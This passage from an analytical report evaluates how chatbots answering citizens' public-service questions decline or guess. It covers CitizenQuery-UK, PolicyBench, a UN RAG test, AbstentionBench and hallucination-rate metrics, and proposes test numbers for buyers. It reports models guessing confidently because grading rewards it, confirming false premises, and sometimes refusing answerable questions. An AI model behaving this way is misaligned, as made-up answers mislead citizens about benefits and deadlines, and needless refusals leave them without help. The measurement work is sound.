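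*OpenGovCorpus*, by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, presented an earlier version of the benchmark at a workshop in 2025 and reported a different result, that sample answers strongly improved performance. That version used 7,500 question-and-answer pairs and a different set of graders. The effect of sample answers may depend on how researchers grade the models' responses.

Majithia and colleagues conclude from the low abstention rates that models hardly ever say "I don't know", that users may therefore trust them too much, and that a trustworthy model has to acknowledge that it is fallible. They suspect a commercial motive, since a company that lets its chatbot admit ignorance may look weaker than its competitors. The Open Data Institute goes further, saying that "no advice is better than bad advice when it comes to citizen queries". That is too simple as a general rule, because the answer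 depends on how bad the advice is and what people do without it. The benchmark's support for even the milder conclusion depends on how well it counted declines and how many there should have been.

### How far to trust the counts

Human reviewers found that the classifier mistook a valid answer for a decline in 0.67% of cases. Eight of the 11 zero-shot abstention rates are below that error rate. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat only Kimi-K2's rate as clearly above the expected error.

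But the error rate is uncertain. The sample is described as 100 outputs, which cannot yield a rate of 1 in 150. Even if 150 answers were checked and one was wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 0.02% to 3.7%.

The classifier's false-positive rate also cannot be the same for every model. At 1 in 150, it should have wrongly flagged about 49 of Qwen3-32B's 7,355 answers even if the model never declined, but it flagged none. Llama 3.3 70B had about 12 flags and GPT-OSS-20B about 16, also far below 49. The classifier probably reacts to phrasing that differs between models, so subtracting 0.67% from each row would not correct the table.

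The classifier's training gives another reason to expect this. Wang and colleagues trained it on replies from six 2023 models to 939 questions that a responsible model should not simply answer, such as requests for help with crime. When they tested it on a model left out of its training, it labelled 88.8% of replies correctly on average, but only 76.5% of those from Meta's LLaMA-2. (Some of those mistakes would not matter here, because a refusal and "I don't know" both count as declining.) The classifier's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where it is called *longformer-action-ro*, gives a higher accuracy of 96.4% but does not identify the data behind the figure and leaves the section on intended uses blank. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing chatbots for safety, mentions this family of classifiers and warns that they may not capture how a particular application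 phrases its refusals.

Majithia and colleagues do not report how often the classifier made the opposite error of counting a real decline as an answer. If it missed declines in 0.5% of all replies, enough to double the abstention rate of many of these models, a random check of 100 replies would find none of them about 60% of the time.

Still, ordinary classifier errors could not overturn the main finding. For Llama 3.3 70B to have a true abstention rate of 5%, the classifier would have had to miss 97% of the model's declines. That could happen only if it missed a whole category of them, most likely referrals, which fall under label 3. The safest reading is that these models rarely refused outright or said they did not know the answer. How often they referred people elsewhere without answering is unknown.

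A larger model used as a judge might not do better. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) compares one such judge with people on 200 replies. They agreed on 89%, and the judge found abstentions in 44% of replies while the people found them in 46%. These totals are close because the judge's errors mostly cancelled out. By these figures, it wrongly flagged about 9 of the roughly 108 replies that people considered answers and missed about 13 real abstentions. In a test where almost every reply is an answer, few missed abstentions would offset the false ones. A judge that wrongly flagged answers at the same rate would report that a model which never declines does so about 8% of the time.

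Other checks have found similar faults. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), an automatic detector found 43 abstentions among 100 replies while people found 33, mostly because the detector gave too much weight to cautious language in replies that went on to answer. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people rejected the label for 136 of 500 replies that a model judge had flagged as refusals.

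Checking flagged replies by hand takes little time when declines are rare. The classifier flagged about 275 zero-shot replies across all 11 models, and one person could read them in a day or two to remove the false alarms. To find missed declines, testers need to check replies that the classifier did not flag, particularly those with label 3 and those just below the 0.925 cut-off. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly labelled 300 replies by hand when choosing the judge for AbstentionBench, using a preliminary judge to select a sample that would include both kinds of error.

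The ChatGPT rates are also imprecise because they are based on so few declined replies. With 500 questions, 0.20% is one reply, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, which includes nearly every other rate in the table. ChatGPT 4.1's 0.60% is three replies, too few to show that it is the more cautious model.

### What the models were asked to do

The test also made declining less likely. The published instructions describe the model as an assistant that provides advice and support to UK citizens, and direct it to answer with "a concise, factual response" based on UK government advice. They do not mention the option of declining, asking for more information or referring the person elsewhere, and all three sample exchanges contain full answers.

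The results therefore show how often a model declines when nobody has told it that it may. A department would normally write its own instructions, and a model that declined 0.2% of these questions might decline many more if the instructions allowed it to. The benchmark cannot show whether the model would then decline the right questions.

The sample answers seem to have made most models decline more often, although none of the samples showed a model declining. Claude 4.5 Haiku went from about 28 declines to about 112. Its replies were almost as long as before, so the classifier probably wasn't mistaking shorter replies for refusals. Someone would have to read the 112 replies to tell whether the model had become more cautious or the classifier had misread a change of style.

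The most important limit of this measure is that every question was supposed to be answerable. Qwen 2.5 72B wrote each one from a GOV.UK page that contained the answer, under instructions to ask only about "definite information". A model that knew GOV.UK perfectly would therefore have an abstention rate of 0%. Kimi-K2 had the highest zero-shot abstention rate and the lowest factuality score. Majithia and colleagues suggest that it may have declined because it lacked knowledge, and that such behaviour may be worth encouraging. They may be right, but a better-informed model would have had less reason to decline.

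The benchmark records how often the models declined to answer, but not what they knew. It therefore does not establish what Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* says the results showed, that chatbots rarely admitted when they did not know an answer.

A low abstention rate is a weakness only if the model also makes many errors, so judging it requires an error rate. Suppose a model declines 0.4% of questions and would get 10% wrong if it answered them all. Even if every decline replaced a wrong answer, declining would prevent only 4% of its errors. If the model would get only 0.5% wrong, the same abstention rate could prevent up to 80% of its errors. CitizenQuery-UK reports the abstention rate, but its factuality score is not an error rate.

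### What the factuality score leaves out

A claim counts as supported only if the reference answer contains it. If a model adds a true and useful fact from another GOV.UK page, precision falls just as it would for a false claim. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score even though it gave the longest answers, which this rule should penalize.

A reference answer of 499 characters is only a few sentences long and might contain about 8 facts. With roughly 17 extra claims, Claude's typical answer would contain 25. If each reference fact can support only one claim, then at most 8 of the 25 have support. Precision is 8/25, or 0.32. With perfect recall, F1@K is

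2 × 0.32 × 1 / (0.32 + 1) = 0.48

Claude's reported average is 0.87. Reaching that with perfect recall would require a reference with 8 facts to support about 19 of the 25 claims.

The guess that the reference answer contains 8 facts makes little difference. For strict matching to give 0.87 with that many extra claims, the reference answer would need about 57 facts, leaving fewer than nine characters for each. A few very long answers can't explain the high average either. The published spread of scores implies that at least three-quarters of Claude's answers scored above 0.82, and with 8 reference facts, strict matching would allow those answers no more than three extra claims each.

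The judge must therefore have accepted many claims that did not correspond to a separate fact in the reference. Some of this is reasonable, since one fact can support several claims that restate it or follow from it. But the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model and may also have accepted claims merely because they were plausible and on topic. Majithia and colleagues report only minor differences between its judgements and those of people, but warn that it may have favoured its own answers, because it was one of the 11 models tested.

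The verbosity figures should also be read with some caution, because the people who checked the pipeline found that the model split texts into two or three more items than they did. Majithia and colleagues expect this error to cancel out, since the model splits the reference in the same way. It will not cancel fully if the model over-splits long texts more than short ones.

The reference answers can also be at fault. Majithia and colleagues print a sample about an employer who needs HMRC's help to pay an employee's tax refund. According to the sample, the money normally takes three weeks "but it can take up to 10 days" if the employer provides bank details, which makes the quicker option sound like a delay. The dataset also lists this employer as under 18. GOV.UK changes constantly, so some reference answers will be out of date by now, and a model with newer information would lose marks for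 being right. The team plans regular updates.

For these reasons, a score of 0.87 does not mean that 87% of answers were correct, or even that 87% of claims were. The distribution of scores may be more informative than the average. ChatGPT 5.2, which declined to answer just one of the 500 questions, had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.33. If one answer in seven scored close to zero and the rest scored around 0.95, the mean and standard deviation would almost exactly match those reported. About 70 answers would then have hardly any support in the reference.

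That is the strongest sign in the benchmark that a model answered questions it should have declined, but it is indirect. Some of the 70 may be good answers that scored badly because the reference was poor or the judge made a mistake. An expert could check them against GOV.UK in a few days and calculate the missing error rate.

### Newer tests

The newest models in CitizenQuery-UK date from late 2025, and no rerun on their successors seems to have appeared by December 2026. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) cites CitizenQuery-UK as one of the few benchmarks for government information, but tests its own 39 models on German-language material. The closest newer test is *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten models that could search the web 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Each question had eight options,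 one or more of them correct, and a model had to choose all the correct options and no others.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78% right. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions. Liu and colleagues did not measure abstention, but their results are another reason to be wary of F1@K, because the three models that appear in both tests rank in the opposite order. GPT-5.2 scored 68%, Gemini 3 Flash 62% and Claude Haiku 4.5, the leader on CitizenQuery-UK, only 45%. The tests differ in country, format and access to search, so both orders could be right. But a department could easily choose a different model depending on which ranking it used.

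The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact has taken a slower approach. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the replies by hand. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated rules as current, and several models gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, the same mistake Qwen3-32B made about the maternity grant. Twenty-two questions are too few to give a precise error rate for all public services, but repeating them shows whether a person who asks on a different day gets a different answer.

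Liu and colleagues also recorded when models chose to search, which is a little like choosing not to answer from memory. If a model can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong, it should be more accurate on those it answers without searching than on the full set with search turned off. This was true of six of the seven models that skipped search often enough to measure. Mistral Large 3 got 45% right when it chose not to search, compared with 32% across all questions without search. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse on the questions it chose to answer from memory, but it skipped search on 86% of all questions, so it was barely selective. Most of these models could therefore identify, to some extent, the questions they were likely to get wrong, but Mistral Large 3 was still wrong more than half the time when it answered from memory.

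## Testing whether a model declines the right questions

Suppose two models would each get 10% of citizen queries wrong if they answered every one, and each declines 5% of the queries. If one declines only queries it would have got wrong, its selective risk falls to 5.3%, while the other's stays at about 10% if it declines at random. A benchmark that only counts declines, as CitizenQuery-UK does, cannot distinguish the two models.

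The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask each model the declined questions again, instruct it not to decline, and grade the answers.

### The risk-coverage curve

A department can usually make a service more or less cautious by moving its confidence threshold, so a test at one threshold shows only part of the service's behaviour. A risk-coverage curve shows how it behaves across the full range of thresholds. To draw the curve, the tester makes the model answer every question, records its confidence in each answer and sorts the answers from most to least confident. The tester then works down the list, calculating selective risk at each level of coverage.

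The table below compares two models that would each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. One model's confidence scores are useful but imperfect, while the other's are unrelated to whether its answers are right.

| Questions answered | Wrong answers, useful scores | Selective risk | Wrong answers, random scores | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 20% |
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 20% |
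| 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 8 | 20% |
| 50 | 2 | 4% | 10 | 20% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 12 | 20% |
| 70 | 5 | 7.1% | 14 | 20% |
| 80 | 8 | 10% | 16 | 20% |
| 90 | 13 | 14.4% | 18 | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 | 20% |

If a department can accept one wrong answer in 20, the model with useful scores can answer 60 of the questions. The model with random scores can't meet that standard no matter how many questions it declines.

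The area under the curve is roughly the average of the ten selective risks in the table, which is 6.3% for the model with useful scores and 20% for the other. Lower is better, but the area mixes how accurate a model's answers are with how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that got only 5 questions in 100 wrong and had random scores would have an area of 5%, better than 6.3%, even though it would decline questions at random. The area also gives equal weight to levels of coverage that no department would choose, such as answering one question in ten. The curve itself is more useful, particularly over the range of coverage where the service might operate.

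Drawing the curve requires a confidence score for every answer. A chatbot that returns only text gives a single point, so the tester has to change the chatbot's instructions to get more points.

### Building questions that a model ought to decline

A model should decline some questions no matter how much it knows. Four kinds matter most for public services, and testers can create all of them by altering answerable questions.

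| Kind of question | Example | How to build it | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer absent from the documents | How much is the Pregnancy and Baby Payment? | Remove the passage that gives the amount | Explain that the documents don't give it and link to mygov.scot |
| Missing personal fact | When is my charity's tax return due? | Delete the charity's legal form from a complete question | Ask for the legal form |
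| False premise | How do I claim the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Glasgow? | Change one fact in a question with a true premise | Correct the premise and name the Scottish payment |
| Outdated rule | How much is the Scottish payment for a first child? | Pick a rule that changed after the model's training ended | Withhold the old figure and link to the current page |

Each altered question needs a matching question that the model should answer, such as the same question about the maternity grant from a woman in Carlisle. Without these matching questions, a model that declined everything would get full marks. The outdated-rule test applies mainly to models that work from memory, because a service that can retrieve the current page should answer.

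### Singapore's leave-one-out test

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has helped automate the test for absent answers. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes a free software library, KnowOrNot, and PolicyBench, a benchmark built with it.

The library starts from a set of short questions and answers drawn from official text. For immigration and pensions, the team took these from the government's published lists. For health insurance and driving theory, a language model broke the text into single facts and wrote a question about each. Filters then discarded questions that resembled one another, so that no entry should reveal the answer to another. To test each question, the library uses a "leave-one-out" design, which removes that question's entry and gives the tested model some or all of the others. Since the answer is no longer in the documents, the model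 should always decline, and nobody has to judge case by case.

PolicyBench has 331 questions: 135 on immigration, 112 on pensions, 55 on driving and 29 on health insurance. Foo and colleagues tested one model, the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with three prompts. Under the basic prompt, the model had to cite a fact from the documents or write "no citation". Under the conservative prompt, it had to rely strictly on the documents or reply "I don't know". The opinion prompt presented the documents as a person's beliefs, and the model had to answer as that person would. This technique is meant to stop the model from adding information that isn't in the documents.

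The team also varied what the model received. It got no documents, all the remaining entries, the five entries most similar to the question, or the five most similar to some hypothetical answers that a model had made up as search terms. A model judge sorted the replies into declines and answers, and graded the answers as fully correct, partially correct or mostly incorrect. Foo and colleagues report the share of answers in the top two grades, called "acceptable" here. Converting their percentages gives these results for every 100 questions, with rounding:

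| Prompt | Documents supplied | Declined | Acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 2 | 24 | 75 |
| Basic | All remaining | 27 | 19 | 54 |
| Basic | Five closest to the question | 40 | 18 | 42 |
| Basic | Five closest to made-up answers | 39 | 14 | 47 |
| Conservative | All remaining | 49 | 13 | 38 |
| Conservative | Five closest to the question | 61 | 13 | 26 |
| Conservative | Five closest to made-up answers | 60 | 11 | 29 |
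| Opinion | All remaining | 32 | 19 | 49 |
| Opinion | Five closest to the question | 38 | 16 | 46 |
| Opinion | Five closest to made-up answers | 39 | 15 | 46 |

With the basic prompt and no documents, GPT-4o declined 6 of the 331 questions and answered about 75% of the 331 incorrectly. The conservative prompt with five documents cut that to 26%, a large gain for a change of wording and a search step.

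But GPT-4o was not much better at choosing what to decline. Compared with the basic prompt and no documents, it declined 59 more questions in every 100. About 48 of these declines replaced wrong answers and 11 replaced acceptable ones. Declining 59 answers at random would have replaced about 45 wrong ones and 14 acceptable ones. Selective risk, the share of given answers that were wrong, fell only from 76% to 67%, and with just 130 answers to grade, chance could account for some of that. Under the assumptions used earlier to illustrate the confidence threshold, a service should not have given any of these answers.

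The results by subject show the same weakness. With the conservative prompt and five documents, GPT-4o declined the largest share of questions on driving rules, the subject it knew best. It declined 46 of the 55 driving questions and got 3 acceptably right, whereas without documents it answered all 55 and got 28 acceptably right. On pensions, where it was right only about a fifth of the time from memory, it declined 57 of 112 questions in the same setting and got 38 of its 55 answers wrong.

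Foo and colleagues suggest that models are most uncertain when a question is either too general or too specialised. A simpler explanation may be how similar the documents are to one another. The driving rules are independent, so when the right one is missing, the five closest probably look irrelevant. The pension questions overlapped so much that the team had to filter them more strictly, and those that remained may still have been similar enough for the model to answer when it should have declined. If so, a department should expect this mistake most often where its guidance has many similar pages, as benefits guidance often does.

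The eight answers about health insurance are too few to support a separate conclusion. The paper explains why four of them (50%) were acceptable, its highest rate with documents.

Foo and colleagues' counts of declines are more reliable than those in CitizenQuery-UK. They instructed the judge to count any attempt at an answer as an answer, and its labels differed from human labels on only 4 of 338 replies. The judge was less reliable at grading the answers, where it matched human grades on 86% of 206 answers and marked about a quarter of the acceptable ones as wrong. It also marked some wrong answers as acceptable, and the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in the totals. An answer that left out a deadline or an eligibility condition counted as wrong even if everything in it was true.

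### Checking answers with a search engine

A working service has no reference answers to check its replies against, so a department might use a second model to look things up and block errors. Foo and colleagues tried this with a version of Google's Gemini that could search the web. It labelled 59% of the mostly incorrect answers as factual, 21% as non-factual and 20% as uncertain.

The checker was reliable when it labelled an answer non-factual, since almost 99% of those answers were mostly incorrect. Its factual label meant little, because 66% of the answers that received it were mostly incorrect too. A guardrail that blocked only the answers labelled non-factual would stop about a fifth of the errors and hardly any acceptable answers. Blocking those labelled uncertain as well would stop about two-fifths of the errors, but also 11% to 15% of the acceptable answers.

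Some of the 59% may come from different definitions of a wrong answer. A checker that searches for false statements can pass an answer that omits a deadline, but the judge would rightly mark that answer as unacceptable. This is a reason to grade a checker on whether people could safely act on the answers it passes. Search-equipped models have improved since this test, but a supplier who offers such a checker should still be able to show how many wrong answers it passes.

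### Testing both kinds of mistake

PolicyBench contains only questions that a perfect model would decline, which is the opposite limitation to CitizenQuery-UK's. A department could run each question twice, once with the entry that answers it and once without.

The United Nations International Computing Centre and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, tested both sides on a system meant for public release. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAG system, which answers questions from World Bank documents using Apertus, an open model developed in Switzerland. For comparison, the team ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with the same retrieval.

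The hardest questions to decline were on-topic ones that the documents could not answer. To create them, a language model took true statements from the documents, invented variations on them and wrote questions about those variations. The team kept a question only if three separate search methods found no answer to it anywhere in the collection. The team also added 200 trivia questions and two sets of questions that the documents did answer.

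| | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, answer absent (496 questions) | 22.6% | 72.2% |
| Declined, unrelated trivia (200) | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Declined, answer in one document (189) | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Declined, answer spread over documents (136) | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Correct, answer in one document | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Correct, answer spread over documents | 58.5% | 85.7% |

GPT-5 declined over three times as many of the questions whose answers were absent as Apertus did, but hardly any more of the answerable ones. A model can therefore decline far more of the questions it should without declining many more answerable ones.

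One of Apertus's failures would be hard for a user to spot. When asked about a livestock project in Nigeria that was not in the documents, it described a different project and cited a real file. GPT-5 replied that the materials did not describe the project. A citation shows only that the file exists, so testers need to open the file and check whether it supports the answer.

The value of a decline also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Suppose one question in ten has no answer in the documents and the rest are like the single-document set. GPT-5 would decline about 11.5% of all questions, and more than a third of those declines would be on questions the documents could answer. Apertus would decline about 6%, with nearly two-thirds of its declines on answerable questions. Some of those answerable questions might otherwise have received a wrong answer, so not every such decline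 is needless. But even a low refusal rate on answerable questions can account for many of the refusals the public sees.

### Missing facts and the effect of reasoning

Citizens' questions often leave out information needed to answer them, whereas in Singapore and at the UN the information was missing from the documents. AbstentionBench covers this and other situations in which a model should not give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total, and tested 20 models. For mathematics and science, they copied questions that came with background details and removed the details from the copies, so that each unanswerable question had an answerable version.

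The benchmark mainly measures recall, the share of questions a model should decline that it did decline. It also measures precision, the share of declines that were warranted. Precision was generally high, so the models seldom declined without cause. Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions about things nobody knows to almost zero on a set of medical questions that left out details about the patient. A question about benefits that leaves out the person's savings or household is much more like the medical questions. The benchmark counts even answers with caveats as declines, so a strict definition can't explain the low scores.

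Larger models did no better. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had almost the same average recall. More accurate models were not reliably better either, and they tended to decline less often on questions whose answers had changed since their training.

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models their developers had started from. The reasoning models answered more questions correctly but were on average 24% worse at declining. They often made up the missing detail and answered anyway. Sometimes there was doubt in the written reasoning but not in the final answer. When the team let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed level or fell.

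Tülu is a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The early stages, which used example replies and human preferences, improved declining in most situations but made it worse for questions with missing context. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, then reduced declining. A prompt that described when to decline raised recall somewhat for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

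A more capable version of a model may decline less, so it makes sense for buyers to test the exact version and settings that the service will use. It is less clear how far the finding extends, because it rests mainly on two pairs of models, the results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the team varied its reasoning effort, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Questions with a false premise

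People's questions often contain a mistake, and a model that answers such a question as asked will confirm the mistake. Dandapani and colleagues tested this with 110 claims from the World Bank documents. They altered one detail in each claim and put the altered claim into a question of the form "Given that [claim], ...?" For example, they changed a fund that paid only for connections to the main electricity grid into one that also paid for off-grid power, then asked which kinds of electrification it financed.

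Apertus corrected the false claim in 7.3% of cases and GPT-5 in 18.2%. GPT-5 did about the same without the documents, at 19.1%. In the electricity example, Apertus misidentified the fund as an American aid agency and agreed that it paid for both. Adding politically loaded language to the questions did not make the models more likely to accept false claims when they had documents, and GPT-5 corrected more of the claims.

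Dandapani and colleagues count every reply without a correction as accepting the premise, which gives Apertus an acceptance rate of 92.7%. This figure probably exaggerates the problem. In the electricity example, GPT-5 replied that the documents did not mention the fund and that it could not say what the fund paid for. It misled nobody, but a reply like that can count as acceptance because it does not contradict the claim. A test for a public service should separate three outcomes: correcting the premise, declining without correcting it, and answering as if it were true.

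The team also separately analysed the claims for which a system had answered correctly when the question contained the true version. Apertus still accepted the false version of 53% of these claims and GPT-5 with documents 54%, although these figures come from just 15 and 24 claims. GPT-5 without documents accepted 74% of 74 claims. The team wanted to test whether models accept a falsehood even when they have the correct information, but the true version of the question can contain its own answer. A model that repeats whatever the question asserts would get the true version right and the false version wrong. To test knowledge properly, the tester should ask a neutral question, such as "Does the fund pay for off-grid power?"

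These premises were about development finance, and citizens will make different mistakes. The best source of realistic examples is probably the questions people already bring to helplines and advice services.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

For current models, the most widely available figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Its benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions in fields including law, health and business. The firm publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which sounds like the share of answers that are made up. It is in fact the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

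hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The firm put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*) and at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*), with both models on their maximum reasoning setting. The lowest rate on the firm's current list is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon on high.

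A model with a higher hallucination rate can still give fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, is 20/40, or 50%. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 20/80, or 25%. Another model gets 90 right and 8 wrong, and declines 2. Its hallucination rate is 8/10, or 80%, but its selective risk is 8/98, or about 8%.

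A model with a low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon was the frontier model least likely to hallucinate on benchmarks. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is close behind the two Google models at 8%. If such a small model answered 5 questions in 100 correctly and gave wrong answers to 8% of the rest, it would give about 8 wrong answers for every 5 right ones.

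Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the list, got 79% of questions right on its maximum setting. Its overall score of 67 appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or got partly right about 9%. That gives a hallucination rate of about 57% but a selective risk of about 13%, so a buyer needs to see the underlying counts.

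The overall score gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right answer did good, the model's 79 right and 12 wrong answers would score 79 − 108 = −29, worse than declining every question. A model that knew only 50 answers and guessed wrongly on 4% of the rest would score 50 − 18 = 32. A department that fears errors could reasonably prefer the less knowledgeable model. However, the questions are deliberately hard and models answer them from memory, so neither score predicts how a service would do if it could consult GOV.UK pages.

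These results also bear on the AbstentionBench finding. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% on medium effort, but Artificial Analysis reported 11% on high effort in October, so more reasoning may still encourage guessing. Even 11% is low, though, which suggests that reasoning models need not be poor at declining. OpenAI's models have also improved. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that their rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not strictly comparable, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

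Companies also use "hallucination rate" for other measures. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2%, which the company later changed to 2%. The two organisations must be measuring different things, because a gap between 2% and 51% for one model is too wide to be a disagreement about its behaviour. A buyer given either figure should ask what it is a percentage of.

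### What a buyer should ask for

No published benchmark will show whether a model declines the right questions in a particular service. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues used a language model to screen more than 1,300 papers on tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. They wanted tests that used realistic, connected tasks from public administration and reported both cost and fairness between groups. Of 518 agent benchmarks, eight met the requirements for realism, connected tasks and relevance to the public sector, but none of the eight reported both cost and fairness. Only 1.9% of the 518 measured fairness. The review did not cover simple question answering, and its automatic labels for connected tasks often differed from the researchers' own. But its criteria also apply to chatbots, and a department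 will have to test its own service on its own documents.

A test needs to report at least four numbers, all from one set of realistic questions. Testers ask the model each declined question again so that someone can grade the answer it would have given. The last column uses the service from the start of the report that declined 20 of 100 questions.

| Number | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
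| Coverage | Questions answered / all questions | 80/100 = 80% |
| Selective risk | Wrong answers / questions answered | 8/80 = 10% |
| Errors avoided | Declined questions it would have got wrong / all it would have got wrong | 12/20 = 60% |
| Needless refusals | Declined questions it could have answered properly / all it could have answered properly | 8/80 = 10% |

The supplier should give these figures at the proposed threshold, a stricter one and a looser one, which is enough to sketch the useful part of the risk-coverage curve. The buyer also needs the share declined for each of the four kinds of question the model should decline, because an average could hide that a model handles absent answers well but never asks for a missing fact. The supplier should also report how often a second person disagreed with the grading, separately for declines and answers.

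Evaluators should also report all of these figures separately for the groups most likely to fare worse, such as people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, or people who write in imperfect English. Small tests include too few answers for each group to do this reliably. If a service gets 5% of its answers wrong, grading 1,000 answers will measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. With 200 answers the margin is 3 points, so a test with only 200 answers for Scotland could not reliably distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 7%.

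## Why models seldom decline

A language model can be unsure of an answer and still give it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to the way developers grade their models. It compares a model to a student who guesses in an exam because a blank answer earns no marks.

### How grading rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" score the same. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* points on average and declining scores 0. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing scores an average of 0.25 points. A clarifying question scores 0, so a response that asks for a charity's legal form scores no better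 than one with a made-up deadline.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and model versions, so a developer who picks the most accurate version will tend to pick one that guesses. Adding a search tool doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better than declining when the search finds nothing useful.

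Models first learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, which leaves gaps in what they know. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not seen often enough. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that after this stage the share of such facts a model gets wrong will be at least about the share that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline those questions, but accuracy grading discourages declining.

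### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then earns an average of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* > *t*. This is a special case of Chow's rule.

Suppose a model is 60% sure that the woman in Glasgow can claim the maternity grant. Ordinary grading gives it an average of 0.6 points for answering, so it should answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 and answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but the formula makes it 3.)

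The next table shows this scoring for the service that declined 20 of 100 questions and got 8 wrong. If it had answered every question, it would have gotten 20 wrong.

| How the service is scored | Declines 20 | Answers all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions handled | 80 | 100 |
| Right answers only | 72 | 80 |
| Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | 64 | 60 |
| Penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | 48 | 20 |
| Penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) | 0 | −100 |

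Under ordinary grading, the service that answers everything scores higher, even though 12 of the 20 declines prevented a wrong answer. The model would have answered the other 8, or 40%, correctly, so declining scores better once the threshold exceeds 0.4.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025), an announcement published with the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI has released several generations of models since.

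| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini did slightly better on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. If o4-mini had declined at random until it answered 48 questions in 100, it would have got about 12 right and 36 wrong. The newer model got 22 right and 26 wrong, so it probably declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. Even so, more than half of its answers were wrong, and it would have scored better by declining every question at any threshold above 0.46.

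The comparison shows that accuracy can hide a large difference in behaviour, but it does not show that grading caused the difference. OpenAI released the more cautious model despite its lower accuracy, so a developer can resist the incentive.

### Changing the grading

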